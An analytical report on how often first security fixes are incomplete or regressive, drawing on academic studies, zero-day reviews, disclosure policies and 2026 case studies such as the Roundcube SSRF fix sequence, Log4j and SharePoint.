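For open-source software, Li and Paxson's 11% is the best of these estimates of how often developers have to correct a first fix more than a day later. They looked for follow-ups in more than one place and judged by reading whether the first fix had failed. The data are ten years old and the sample is small, but the known omissions all make the estimate too low. Woo and colleagues' adjusted range of 4% to 7% is compatible with this, since their method leaves out many faulty fixes. Qi and colleagues' 2.6% is better understood as the share of vulnerabilities for which the NVD documents an incomplete fix.

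### How long corrections take

Li and Paxson's median of 181.5 days for incomplete fixes is much longer than Woo and colleagues' 64 days for patches reworked for any reason. Part of the difference comes from Li and Paxson's 24-hour rule, which raises the median by removing the quickest corrections; Woo and colleagues set no minimum gap. In Woo and colleagues' data, developers made 68.6% of the later commits within 100 days, though a few came after more than 1,000.

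The median time to correction for the incomplete fixes in Qi and colleagues' interval table is less than one day. Excluding same-day corrections does not bring it close to Li and Paxson's figure, because developers completed 145 of the remaining 182 fixes (80%) within 30 days. The gap probably arises because the NVD records quick corrections more reliably than slow ones. A follow-up committed before the NVD publishes its record can be included from the start, but one committed six months later is added only if someone reports it. This would make Qi and colleagues' failure rate too low and their correction times too short.

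The time between two commits is not, by itself, a reliable sign that the first fix failed. In Li and Paxson's sample, the median wait was 33 days for regressive fixes, 118.5 days for harmless follow-ups and 181.5 days for incomplete fixes. A researcher who treated every late commit as a correction would therefore count a lot of routine maintenance as failed fixes.

### Comparison with ordinary bug fixes

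Security fixes are usually smaller than other bug fixes, so they might be expected to fail less often. In Li and Paxson's data, the median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes. About 70% of security fixes changed only one file, compared with 55% of the others. A small change gives a developer fewer chances to break something, but it can also mean that the developer blocked only one way of reaching the flaw.

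Li and Paxson cite two earlier estimates for bug fixes in general. Gu and colleagues found that 9% of fixes in three Java projects were bad, and Yin and colleagues found that 15% to 25% of fixes for several Linux variants were problematic. Li and Paxson describe their rates as similar to these or lower. The combined rate of 11.1% is the fairest one to compare, since both earlier figures appear to cover bad fixes in general. It is slightly above the Java figure and below the Linux range.

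These figures don't show that security fixes are safer than ordinary ones. The projects and methods differ, and Li and Paxson's method misses any follow-up that neither refers to the first fix nor appears in the NVD. Li and Paxson conclude that the riskier kind of fix is undetermined. A proper comparison would apply the same search to both kinds of fix in the same projects, over the same length of time.

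### Installing a patch that may be faulty

System administrators have to decide when to install a patch without knowing whether it is faulty. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) studied this decision in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. Administrators who install a patch immediately may suffer from its bugs, but if they wait too long, they may be attacked through the vulnerability.

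*When should one apply security patches?*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes the best time to patch as the point where two curves cross. One is the expected cost of a failed update, which is the recovery cost multiplied by the probability of failure. The other is the expected cost of leaving the system unpatched. The first falls over time as other users discover problems and the vendor replaces bad patches, while the second rises as the risk of an attack builds up. The total cost is lowest, however, when the first curve is falling as fast as the second is rising, which need not be where they cross.

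*Microsoft and Security*, a post on the Bugtraq mailing list by Shostack, one of the study's co-authors, reports that about one patch in six was eventually replaced, usually within about 30 days. This is higher than Li and Paxson's 11%, but the two figures measure different things, because a vendor may replace a patch that was not faulty in Li and Paxson's sense. Shostack added that the study had not compared how serious the problems were. He also warned against judging by experience, because administrators remember the bad patches and forget the ones that worked.

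The failure rate affects whether it is better to install a patch immediately or wait. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bad patch wastes 10 hours of work and a break-in wastes 500. If one patch in six is bad, installing immediately loses about 1.7 hours on average. Even if waiting a month avoided every bad patch, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that month were below about 0.33%.

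Regressive fixes matter more than incomplete ones when deciding whether to install a fix immediately. An incomplete fix that breaks nothing usually leaves the system no less secure than before, so delaying it gains little. If we replace one in six with Li and Paxson's 4.8% rate for regressive fixes, the expected loss from installing immediately falls to about half an hour. Waiting would then make sense only if the chance of a break-in were below about 0.1%.

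## How often attacked or purchased vulnerabilities are failed fixes

Some security teams measure what share of the vulnerabilities that attackers have used, or that researchers have sold, result from failed fixes. Their figures range from 10% to more than 40%. These can't be compared directly with the 3% to 11% from code histories, which is the share of fixes that fail.

### A bypass used in attacks

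IT service companies use N-able's program N-central to monitor and control their clients' computers from one server. On 31 July 2026, N-able noticed unusual activity on a customer's network and found that an attacker was getting past the server's login check. According to Help Net Security's *N-able ships second N-central hotfix as attackers keep exploiting CVE-2026-18577* (2026), the flaw the attacker used bypassed the fix for an earlier one, CVE-2026-18556. The attacker had apparently found a variation that the first fix did not check for.

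From the server, the attacker used N-central's remote-control feature to reach the clients' machines. The security firm Sophos saw the attacker reset administrators' passwords and disable security software. Microsoft suspects Storm-1175, a ransomware group that usually exploits recently patched vulnerabilities and often deploys ransomware within days of first access.

N-able released a hotfix for N-central in early August and a second later that month, which customers had to install even if they already had the first. N-able described the second as extra hardening and did not say whether attackers had got around the first. At least one fix had failed, and possibly two. Studies of public code repositories would miss both because N-central's source code is not public.

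### Zero-days related to earlier flaws

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the supplier knows about it or has a fix. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, began tracking these attacks systematically in 2019. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020, or 25%, were closely related to flaws that were already public.

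Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect* (2021) put the share at "more than a third", but without double counting it is seven of 24 flaws, or 29%. The article added three poorly patched flaws to the six, which would make nine, or 37.5%. Two of those three, one in Internet Explorer and one in Windows, were already among the six.

Adding the two groups is also misleading because the six were related to previously reported flaws, while the three were exploited flaws whose own fixes turned out to be faulty. The failure rate for fixes is therefore three out of 24, or 12.5%, which is close to Li and Paxson's 11%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 31%.

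Even the 25% overstates the share of failed fixes, because Stone's count includes variants as well as bypasses. She calls a patch complete only if it removes the flaw and all its variants. The font library FreeType is an example of a failed fix. Its developers added a size check after a 2014 report, but the program ran the check after shortening an image's width and height to 16 bits. An image with dimensions too large for 16 bits could still pass, and attackers used this in 2020.

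By contrast, a flaw in Apple's Safari did not involve a failed Apple fix. Apple and Microsoft had each maintained their own copy of some Adobe font code for over 20 years, and the Safari flaw resembled one that a researcher had reported to Microsoft in 2014. Stone doubts that Apple could have been expected to pick up Microsoft's repair. The flaw in Chrome for Android was also in a different component from the flaw it most resembled. Excluding these two, at most four of the 24, or 17%, were failed fixes.

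The share was higher in 2022. By 15 June, Stone (2022) had counted 18 zero-days, at least nine of which were variants of flaws that suppliers had already patched. Four of those were variants of zero-days from 2021. For the full year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of 41 zero-days, or 41%, were variants. Eight of the 17 were related to zero-days from 2020 or 2021. Google gives these eight as more than 20% of the total, but they are 19.5%.

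Some of the 17 had a sound first fix that a later change undid. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced it in 2016. A later change also undid the fix for a Windows flaw known as PetitPotam. Better regression tests, which check that old bugs stay fixed, might have prevented both flaws from returning.

Google thinks the rise since 2020 probably has a combination of causes. It suggests that defenders may have become better at recognising variants or at detecting attacks that use them, that attackers may be using more variants, and that suppliers may be fixing flaws less thoroughly. The rise could also be due to chance. Even if the true share had not changed, samples of 24 and 41 would differ by at least this much nearly one time in five.

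All these counts also depend on which attacks someone detects. An attack that resembles a known one may be easier to spot, which would make variants look more common than they are.

### Purchased bugs and shorter deadlines

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which belongs to the security company Trend Micro, buys vulnerabilities from independent researchers and reports them to the suppliers. In September 2022, its communications manager, Dustin Childs, told the journalist Billy Hurley that 10% to 20% of the bugs ZDI bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. He said that patch quality had fallen over the previous couple of years.

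ZDI had already changed its disclosure deadlines in response. A disclosure deadline is the time a supplier has to release a fix before the finder publishes information about the flaw, and ZDI's standard deadline is 120 days. In August 2022, Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced shorter ones for flaws left by faulty patches:

- **30 days** for most critical flaws that attackers are exploiting or are expected to exploit
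- **60 days** for critical and high-severity flaws if the first patch gives some protection
- **90 days** for less severe flaws that attackers are not expected to exploit soon

One of Gorenc's reasons was the cost to customers of installing a patch again after the supplier re-releases it. He also complained that suppliers were communicating less about their patches, which made it harder for customers to judge their risk.

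ZDI's current *Disclosure Policy* sets the same three deadlines. The 60-day deadline applies only if the first patch gives some protection and exploitation is not imminent, and "all other reports" get 90 days. Read literally, this gives a supplier 30 more days if its patch for a critical flaw did nothing than if the patch partly worked, as long as exploitation is not imminent, though ZDI probably did not intend this.

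Under Project Zero's 2020 policy, researchers record an incomplete fix in the original bug report instead of opening a new one, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. Counting reports would therefore give one flaw where ZDI's approach could give two.

Gorenc expected about 1,700 disclosures in 2022. If ZDI bought about that many vulnerabilities, Childs's range would mean 170 to 340 failed fixes in a year. The width of the range suggests a rough estimate. Gorenc promised to track failed patches more closely and adjust the deadlines if necessary, but ZDI has kept the same three deadlines.

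### Why these shares are not failure rates

Suppose suppliers release 10,000 fixes and researchers find bypasses for 300 of them, so 3% of the fixes have failed. If a buyer buys all 300 bypasses and 1,700 other bugs, 15% of its 2,000 purchases involve failed fixes.

The buyer's share is

share of purchases = fcN / (fcN + B)

where N is the number of fixes released, f is the fraction that someone could bypass, c is the fraction of those bypasses that the buyer acquires, and B is the number of other bugs it buys. The buyer can see its own purchases but usually doesn't know N or c. The table shows how much these can matter.

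| | Fixes released | Fixes with a bypass | Bypasses bought | Other bugs bought | Failure rate | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,700 | 3% | 15% |
| Three times as many fixes | 30,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,700 | 1% | 15% |
| Buyer gets only half the bypasses | 10,000 | 600 | 300 | 1,700 | 6% | 15% |
| Half as many other bugs | 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 850 | 3% | 26% |

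In the first three rows, failed fixes make up 15% of purchases, although the failure rates are 1%, 3% and 6%. In the last row, their share of purchases rises to 26% although the fixes are no worse. A higher share of failed fixes among ZDI's purchases is therefore weak evidence that patch quality has fallen. The share could also rise because researchers have learned that studying a new patch is an easy way to find a bug to sell, or because other kinds of bugs have become harder to find.

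The same calculation applies to zero-days if we replace purchases with detected attacks. Google's 41% and Li and Paxson's 7% for incomplete fixes can both be correct because attackers don't pick vulnerabilities at random.

These shares are still useful for deciding where to focus effort. If 15% of purchased bugs are failed fixes, checking fixes more carefully could prevent up to 15% of those purchases.

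### Terra Security's count

In October 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security, published a count that starts with fixes instead of bugs. His team had repeatedly seen a supplier release a fix, someone find a bypass, and the supplier release another. To check whether this happened beyond their own experience, they searched all published CVE records and all GitHub-reviewed advisories for cases in which a later advisory described an earlier fix as incomplete or open to bypass, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*.

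The share of open-source fixes on GitHub that someone reported broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (2026). Yomtov, of the security vendor Terra, calls it an eightfold increase, which implies an earlier rate of about 0.3%, and he found the same jump in CVE records. His advice to keep testing after a scanner reports no problems could help Terra's business, which is a reason to want an independent count.

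The 90-day limit gives old and new fixes the same time to fail, but the 2.3% comes from only a few months of data because a fix had to be released by early July for 90 days to pass before October.

A search of advisory text misses follow-up fixes whose advisories don't mention the first fix, as in Yomtov's own example from Microsoft. In February 2026, Microsoft patched CVE-2026-21510, a Windows flaw that the hacking group APT28 was exploiting. The security company Akamai found a way around the patch, and Microsoft fixed the bypass in April as CVE-2026-32202, in an advisory that does not mention the first CVE number.

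Even the new rate is no higher than we would expect from code histories. Li and Paxson's 7.4% rate of incomplete fixes has no time limit, and fewer than half of those fixes got their next commit within 90 days, so the comparable 90-day rate is below 3.7%. Advisories may now be recording failures that were always common in the code but rarely reported.

Yomtov also found that fixes for vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog were reported as broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors. He thinks the likely reason is that more researchers study the patch for an exploited bug. This happened with a Chrome flaw in Stone's 2020 data. Discovering that attackers had used the flaw led one of Stone's colleagues to look more closely at the existing patch and find that it did not cover every way to trigger the flaw.

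The comparison controls for differences between vendors, but attention is not the only possible cause. Vendors may rush a fix while attacks are under way. The cause could also run the other way, if a faulty fix lets attackers keep using a flaw until CISA adds it to the catalog. The catalog contains some mistakes, but a few would hardly affect a fourfold difference. Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week* (2026) describes three entries that CISA quietly removed, including one added because of a typo.

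### Explaining the rise in 2026

A jump could come from a change in which advisories GitHub reviews, without any change in the fixes. GitHub had finished reviewing only about 8% of the 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, according to a study described in Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* (2026), so even a small shift in which ones it reviews could have an effect.

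GitHub's shift from old advisories to new ones is too small to explain the jump. It had been reviewing both, but had almost finished the old ones by 2025. The figures in @IT's *もう「CVSSで重大→修正急務」は限界 「即対応」脆弱性を9割減らすGitHub推奨の優先順位付け基準* (2026) show that 3,734 of the 4,101 advisories reviewed that year were newly reported. Even if none of the 367 old ones had a fix that later proved faulty, leaving them out would raise the failure rate by only about a tenth.

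The changes in 2026 were much larger. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly number, according to *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Private vulnerability reports had grown from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week. Reviews began to fall behind in mid-April, and some took several weeks. GitHub prioritizes critical issues, so the advisories it reviews first may be for software whose fixes attract more scrutiny. This could explain part of the jump, although GitHub says its standard for a reviewed advisory has not changed.

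The matching rise in CVE records makes a cause specific to GitHub less likely, but the two sources overlap. GitHub is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and published 2,903 CVE records in 2025, according to its review *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. In May 2026 alone, it received almost 4,000 requests for CVE numbers, and it has been granting more than 90% of them. A wave of advisories on GitHub would therefore raise both counts.

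The growing number of advisories cannot alone explain the rise from about 0.3% to 2.3%, because more advisories also mean more fixes in the denominator. At the earlier rate, the 3,734 new advisories in 2025 would include about 11 broken fixes, or roughly one a month. At 2.3%, the 1,560 advisories in May 2026 would include about 36. So while monthly advisories grew about fivefold, monthly reports of broken fixes must have grown about fortyfold. This estimate assumes that each advisory has one fix and that the 2.3% rate applies to May.

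Because the rate started so low, a few projects could noticeably change it. daily.dev's *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE* (2026) reports that one project, the AI agent OpenClaw, published more than 200 advisories on GitHub in three weeks. A single flaw could also raise the rate if Terra counts each failed repair separately. The developers of the webmail program Roundcube fixed one flaw in March 2026, then closed gaps in that fix under three more CVE numbers, released in May, July and August, which could add three broken fixes to the count.

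Better labelling is a weaker explanation. The reported rate would rise if advisory writers became more likely to mention the earlier fix, even if the real rate stayed the same. But for labelling alone to explain an eightfold rise, writers must have gone from mentioning at most one broken fix in eight to mentioning nearly all of them within months. By the broader estimate from Woo and colleagues' data, databases already connected about 41% of the pairs they should have, so perfect labelling would raise the rate about 2.4 times. The CVE Program's rules did not prompt a change either, since their wording on incomplete fixes has been the same since May 2025.

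Developers may also be writing worse fixes because they have more of them to write. Firefox received 61 security fixes in February 2026 and 423 in April, according to Cyber Daily (2026). A maintainer with seven times as many fixes to write has less time to check each one. However, many open-source projects have responded to the increase in reports by leaving flaws unfixed. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic found with its model Claude Mythos Preview and reported to open-source projects. Only about 6% had a known patch at the time of the analysis, but this doesn't show that the fixes developers did release were worse.

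The most likely main cause is that more people and AI systems are examining fixes. They can use a published patch to locate the weak code, and AI systems can now find the kinds of flaws that many bypasses exploit. Older automated tools called fuzzers feed a program malformed input until it crashes, so they miss a faulty permission check that lets the wrong person in without causing a crash.

In Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks says its AI system found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Only 8% were of kinds that fuzzers are good at finding. The company has not named the projects or published CVE numbers, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

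The timing also fits this explanation, since the jump came as Anthropic and OpenAI were announcing models that were particularly good at finding vulnerabilities. But only approved partners could use those models at first, and Terra does not directly blame AI for the rise. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, has led to few public fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, by the security firm VulnCheck's count, only 217 of 5,276 validated vulnerabilities on Anthropic's public list had been fixed by early November. These fixes are too few to explain much of the rise, though people may be using other AI systems to study fixes unrelated to Glasswing.

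Faster discovery could raise the 90-day rate even if the total number of faulty fixes eventually found stays the same. A bypass that a researcher would have taken eight months to notice falls outside the 90-day limit, but it counts if an AI system finds it in eight days. Comparing the share of 2025 and 2026 fixes reported broken within two years would show how much of the rise comes from faster discovery.

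Checking older fixes would be a quicker test. If extra scrutiny is the main cause, people should also be reporting more failures in fixes from 2023 and 2024, long after their first 90 days. If developers have started writing worse fixes, the increase should be limited to recent ones. A more direct test would be to give the same reviewers random samples of fixes from 2025 and 2026, with the same time for each fix, and see which year's fixes they break more often.

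## How first fixes go wrong

Many faulty fixes come from ordinary programming mistakes, such as putting a check in the wrong place or repairing one file and forgetting another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 faulty fixes in the Linux kernel and found three common causes. Some developers stopped a crash without removing its cause, some overlooked similar code elsewhere, and others made a new error in the fix. Liu and colleagues call all 26 "incomplete", although some were regressive.

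### Treating the symptom

CVE-2015-6937 let a user crash the Linux kernel by sending a message through a network socket that was not fully set up. The kernel followed a null pointer, a stored memory address that leads nowhere. The first fix added a check for the null pointer.

The underlying problem was that one part of the kernel could still be setting up the socket while another part was trying to send through it. The follow-up fix, for CVE-2015-7990, added a lock that makes the second part wait until the first has finished.

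In another Linux flaw, CVE-2017-5986, the crash came from an assertion, a line of code that deliberately stops the program if something supposedly impossible happens. The developer removed the assertion, but the kernel then kept running and could release the same memory twice, which was a new vulnerability. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually have to undo this kind of fix and write a different one, because it contains nothing worth extending.

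The flaws in these fixes can be hard to spot because the reported attack stops working. According to Help Net Security, Yomtov argues that a patch blocking only the reported input can make a bug look fixed while leaving it in the underlying code. The patch also shows attackers what the developer thought the bug was.

### Similar code elsewhere

The first fix for CVE-2016-7097, a flaw in several Linux filesystems, left out tmpfs, which stores files in memory. Some program files have a setting that lets anyone who runs them act with the privileges of the file's group. Linux should remove this setting when a user outside the group changes the file's access rules, but the affected filesystems kept it. The first fix corrected several of them, but users could still gain the group's privileges on tmpfs until a follow-up fix, tracked as CVE-2017-5551.

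A first fix can also miss code that is very close to the code it repairs. For CVE-2010-1643, the kernel's source contained two versions of the same function, and a build option determined which one went into the kernel. The developer repaired only one, so kernels built with the other setting stayed vulnerable.

Qi and colleagues suggest that such oversights happen because a vulnerability report often describes a single way to attack the program, so developers block that attack first and find the others later.

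Liu and colleagues used this pattern to look for more faulty fixes. They ran a program called FixMiner on the fixes for 1,615 Linux vulnerabilities to find changes repeated across many similar files, then inspected the candidates by hand for similar files the developer had missed. They report two new cases.

The first fix for CVE-2015-9289, a buffer overflow in drivers for digital television equipment, missed at least five drivers. The drivers stored a message in a six-byte field, but some accepted messages of up to 15 bytes. The fix lowered that limit to six in several drivers, but the ones it missed had no limit at all. The maintainers later added limits to those drivers without requesting a new CVE number.

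In the second case, developers had repaired CVE-2017-1000364, a memory flaw reported in June 2017, for 12 processor families. The developers who added Linux support for another family, NDS32, in 2018 reused old code without the repair. The original fix was not really faulty, because it could not have covered a processor family that Linux did not yet support.

One of the original 26 cases is doubtful for a similar reason. The fix for CVE-2019-14615 was sound in the main version of Linux, but nobody had carried it over to one Ubuntu release. Qi and colleagues would probably class this as a fix for a different branch, and they do not count such fixes as defective.

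### Errors inside the fix

A developer who understands a flaw can still write the fix incorrectly. In CVE-2012-0038, for example, a negative count passed the check that the fix had added. The XFS filesystem read the count from disk as a 32-bit number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 but stored it in a signed variable, which uses half of its possible values for negative numbers. The largest count therefore became −1, which is below the maximum that the check allowed.

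The follow-up, 18 days later, left the check alone and added the word "unsigned" to the line that declared the variable.

The first fix for CVE-2018-7191, the faulty check on network device names, rejected some valid names because it treated every nonzero return value as an error. Many C functions return zero when they succeed, so programmers commonly test for errors with "if (err)", as this fix did. Here, a positive value also meant success, so the follow-up changed the test to "if (err < 0)".

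Liu and colleagues describe several more fixes with small errors:

- **A check that the program could skip.** The fix for CVE-2010-4163 was meant to reject any memory buffer with a length of zero. The program went through a list of buffers but left the loop early if one was misaligned, before reaching the new check. The follow-up moved the check to an earlier line.
- **A confusion of two names.** The fix for CVE-2005-4881 should have cleared two fields with almost identical names. The developer cleared one of them twice, and the other leaked leftover data from memory. The correction came 1,564 days later, more than four years.
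- **The wrong response to an attack.** In CVE-2012-2669, a background program accepted messages from any sender, although only the kernel was supposed to send them. The first fix checked the sender but treated a forged message like a broken connection and shut the program down. The follow-up ignores the message and keeps the program running.

Developers could have caught some of these errors by testing one more input, such as a negative count or a valid device name.

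### How representative the Linux cases are

Liu and colleagues found their cases by searching 17 bug trackers, mailing lists and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect". They filtered the results by hand and removed duplicates. A search like this finds a faulty fix only if someone has described it in those words.

The 26 cases have two CVE numbers each, so the sample seems to exclude follow-up fixes that never got their own number. For example, the first fix and the follow-up share one number in the Linux flaws CVE-2012-0038 and CVE-2018-7191. Liu and colleagues justify their keyword search by claiming that the links on CVE records never include later corrections, but Qi and colleagues found 641 records whose links do. Woo and colleagues, who searched the code, found 152 reworked Linux patches.

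The sample is also too small to show how common each cause is. Liu and colleagues chose 16 of their 26 cases to describe as examples, and give no totals for all 26. In two of the 16, the fix treated a symptom, in four it missed similar code, and in ten it contained a new error.

Faulty fixes in the sample became less frequent after 2010, apart from a rise around 2016. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to more careful patching, but it is weak evidence of an improvement. Most corrections took 50 to 200 days and a few took years, so some recent faults were probably still undiscovered when they finished the work in August 2022. The trend could also reflect changes in how people word CVE records.

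The sample also cannot show whether complicated repairs are more likely to fail, because Liu and colleagues do not compare the 26 first fixes with fixes that worked. The 26 added about 33 lines of code on average and changed two or three files. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Mozilla software by Zhang and colleagues, who found that incomplete security fixes were associated with more complex causes and repairs.

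### Lists of blocked inputs

An email can link to a stylesheet, a file that sets its fonts and layout. The webmail program Roundcube downloads such files through its own server. In CVE-2026-35540, an attacker could send an email whose stylesheet link pointed to a machine on the server's private network. The attacker could not reach that machine directly, but the server would send it a request on the attacker's behalf, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

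The first fix, in March 2026, added a function called is_local_url(). The function checked each link against a list of local and private network ranges before the server followed it, according to *CVE-2026-35540*, an entry in the security company SentinelOne's vulnerability database.

An address is difficult to check because it can be written in many ways. The address 127.0.0.1 always refers to the computer itself, but many programs also accept 127.1, 0x7f.0.0.1 or 2130706433 as the same address. The May fix added support for addresses with fewer than four parts or with parts that are not decimal numbers, according to a changelog from Debian, a Linux distribution that packages Roundcube.

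In July the developers fixed "two new cases", about which Roundcube's *Security updates 1.6.17 and 1.7.2 released* (2026) gives no further detail. The August update, described in Roundcube's *Security updates 1.6.18 and 1.7.3 released* (2026), dealt with two missing network ranges and with domain names from nip.io and sslip.io, services that turn any address into a domain name that leads back to it. Terra's account ends there, but Roundcube's *Security updates 1.6.19 and 1.7.4 released* (2026) lists fixes for two more bypasses.

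| Fix released | CVE number | What the check had missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | CVE-2026-35540 | There was no check | 127.0.0.1 |
| May | CVE-2026-48843 | Unusual ways of writing an address | 127.1 |
| July | CVE-2026-62643 | Two further kinds of local address | Not published |
| August | CVE-2026-75006 | Two network ranges and some domain names | 127.0.0.1.nip.io |
| September | None listed | Names that end in a dot, and older addresses inside newer ones | ::ffff:7f00:1 |

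The CVE records make this sequence unusually easy to follow. The August record, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-75006*, names all three earlier fixes as insufficient.

A blocklist like this works only if the check recognises every input that the rest of the program would interpret as a forbidden one. An attacker needs only one input that passes the check and still leads the server to a private address. Electron's list of forbidden options failed in the same way.

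Domain names are a particular problem because anyone can register one and point it at 127.0.0.1. Blocking nip.io and sslip.io doesn't stop an attacker from using another domain. A stronger fix would have the server look up the name once, test the resulting address, and connect to that same address. If the server looked up the name again before connecting, the attacker could return a different address.

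The alternative is an allowlist, which lists the permitted inputs and rejects everything else. If the developer forgets an entry, some legitimate input stops working but no attacker gets in. But Roundcube could hardly list every website that might host a stylesheet for someone's email. In August its developers also added a basic check on the content the server fetches, which might limit the damage from a bypass, whatever form of address the attacker used.

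### Log4j in December 2021

Developers have to release some first fixes while attackers are exploiting the flaw. The best-known example is the fix for Log4j, a Java library from the Apache Software Foundation that programs use to write log entries. Log4j replaces certain expressions, called lookups, with other data. One kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface that can fetch objects from other servers, for instance over LDAP, a directory protocol.

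Many programs log text from users, such as a login name. In CVE-2021-44228, an attacker could enter a lookup that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would load code from there and run it. Apache gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The table is based on the release notes on Apache's security page for the main series of versions.

| Release | Main changes | What remained |
|---|---|---|
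| 2.15.0 | Turned off lookups in log messages by default; limited JNDI connections to the same machine by default | Lookups through context data in some configurations; ways around the connection limit |
| 2.16.0 | Removed lookups in log messages; turned off JNDI by default | A lookup that referred to itself could crash the program |
| 2.17.0 | Stopped processing nested lookups outside the configuration; removed LDAP | Someone who could edit the configuration could run code through a database feature |
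| 2.17.1 | Restricted that database feature to a local protocol | No further flaw in this sequence |

The gap in Log4j 2.15.0 involved context data, which is extra information that a program attaches to its log entries. If an administrator had set the log format to insert a user's login name through a lookup, an attacker could put a second lookup inside the login name, and Log4j would process that too. The first fix had blocked lookups in the message itself but not those that came in through the format. Apache called the fix incomplete and gave the remaining flaw its own number, CVE-2021-45046.

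Relying too much on allowlists is risky. By default, Log4j 2.15.0 allowed JNDI connections only to the local machine. Researchers found ways around this limit, even though it sounds much safer than a list of forbidden servers. In the next two releases, the developers removed features instead of trying to filter their inputs better.

Apache also underestimated the gap at first. It described CVE-2021-45046 as a denial-of-service flaw with a score of 3.7, then raised the score to 9.0 after security experts found ways to run code on systems with 2.15.0. An administrator who had just installed 2.15.0 and saw the first score might reasonably have put off the next update.

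Some workarounds failed as well. Apache had suggested a setting that turned off lookups in messages, but a program could still trigger them through other functions, including one for formatted text. Deleting the JNDI lookup component from the library stopped attackers from running code remotely, but they could still misuse other kinds of lookup.

Of the four releases, only 2.15.0 was clearly a failed fix. The crash that 2.17.0 prevented, CVE-2021-45105, had been possible since the first test version of Log4j 2, and the security company Field Effect describes it as a separate flaw rather than a variant of the original. The flaw fixed in 2.17.1 was useful only to an attacker who could already edit the logging configuration, and Apache's current policy is not to treat such reports as vulnerabilities.

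Apache's own records give different versions as the fix for the original flaw, CVE-2021-44228. The security page lists it under 2.15.0, while a separate Apache list gives 2.17.0 as the fix. A researcher who used the second list could count both 2.15.0 and 2.16.0 as failed fixes.

### SharePoint in July 2025

Microsoft's SharePoint lets organisations store and share documents, and many run it on their own servers. In its July 2025 monthly update, Microsoft fixed two SharePoint flaws, CVE-2025-49704 and CVE-2025-49706. Attackers could combine them to run code on a server (The Hacker News, 2025).

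On 19 July, Microsoft warned that attackers were breaking into SharePoint servers. In an early version of the warning, preserved in GCVE's vulnerability database entry *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025), Microsoft said the attackers were using "a variant of CVE-2025-49706", newly numbered CVE-2025-53770, and that no patch was available. Microsoft later added a second number, CVE-2025-53771. By 21 July, it had released updates for all three supported versions of SharePoint.

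Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) later described the flaws under attack as "partially addressed by the July Security Update". The earlier term, "variant", suggests a separate flaw that resembles the old one, while "partially addressed" suggests that the first fixes were incomplete.

Microsoft also changed how it matched the CVE numbers. Its early warning connected CVE-2025-53770 with CVE-2025-49706. In later text quoted by The Hacker News, Microsoft instead compares CVE-2025-53770 with CVE-2025-49704, and CVE-2025-53771 with CVE-2025-49706. In both comparisons, Microsoft says the new update has "more robust protections" than the old one.

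Microsoft does not explain in its guidance what the first updates checked or how attackers got past them, so this case, unlike the Linux cases, cannot be matched to a particular coding mistake.

Even the complete updates were not enough for every customer. An attacker who had already copied a server's machine keys, the secret values that SharePoint uses to verify data, could still use them to get back in after the update. Microsoft therefore told administrators to replace the keys.

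Microsoft also released its first fix for the Windows flaw CVE-2026-21510 while attackers were exploiting it. Akamai found that, with the fix installed, a specially made Control Panel item could still make Windows contact an attacker's server and send it the user's NTLM hash, a scrambled form of the password. According to Help Net Security, the bypass was later added to the KEV catalog, which already listed the original flaw.

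### Which types of vulnerability recur

Among the 26 Linux cases, the original flaw most often allowed denial of service, followed by privilege escalation, in which a user gains more rights than they should have. Liu and colleagues recommend more reviewers and testers for these types of flaw. But they do not compare the 26 cases with Linux vulnerabilities in general, so denial-of-service flaws may rank first only because they are common.

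The studies' findings seem to conflict on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Among the vulnerabilities with several patches that Qi and colleagues studied, it was the most common type, with a count of 519, over three times that of the next. But Woo and colleagues found that developers had reworked only five of 1,034 patches for it.

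The 519 includes separate fixes for different branches and changes to documentation, so it is not a count of failures. Cross-site scripting is also the most common type among vulnerabilities with a single patch, so its high rank is little evidence of how often its fixes fail. Qi and colleagues may have counted individual patches here rather than vulnerabilities. Their ten most common types add up to 1,644, which would leave only two of the 1,646 vulnerabilities for all other types.

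Woo and colleagues' figure, however, is probably too low, because a search for reworked lines misses follow-up fixes made in different functions. For example, a web application may display the same user input on several pages, and the first fix may cover one page while the follow-up covers another.

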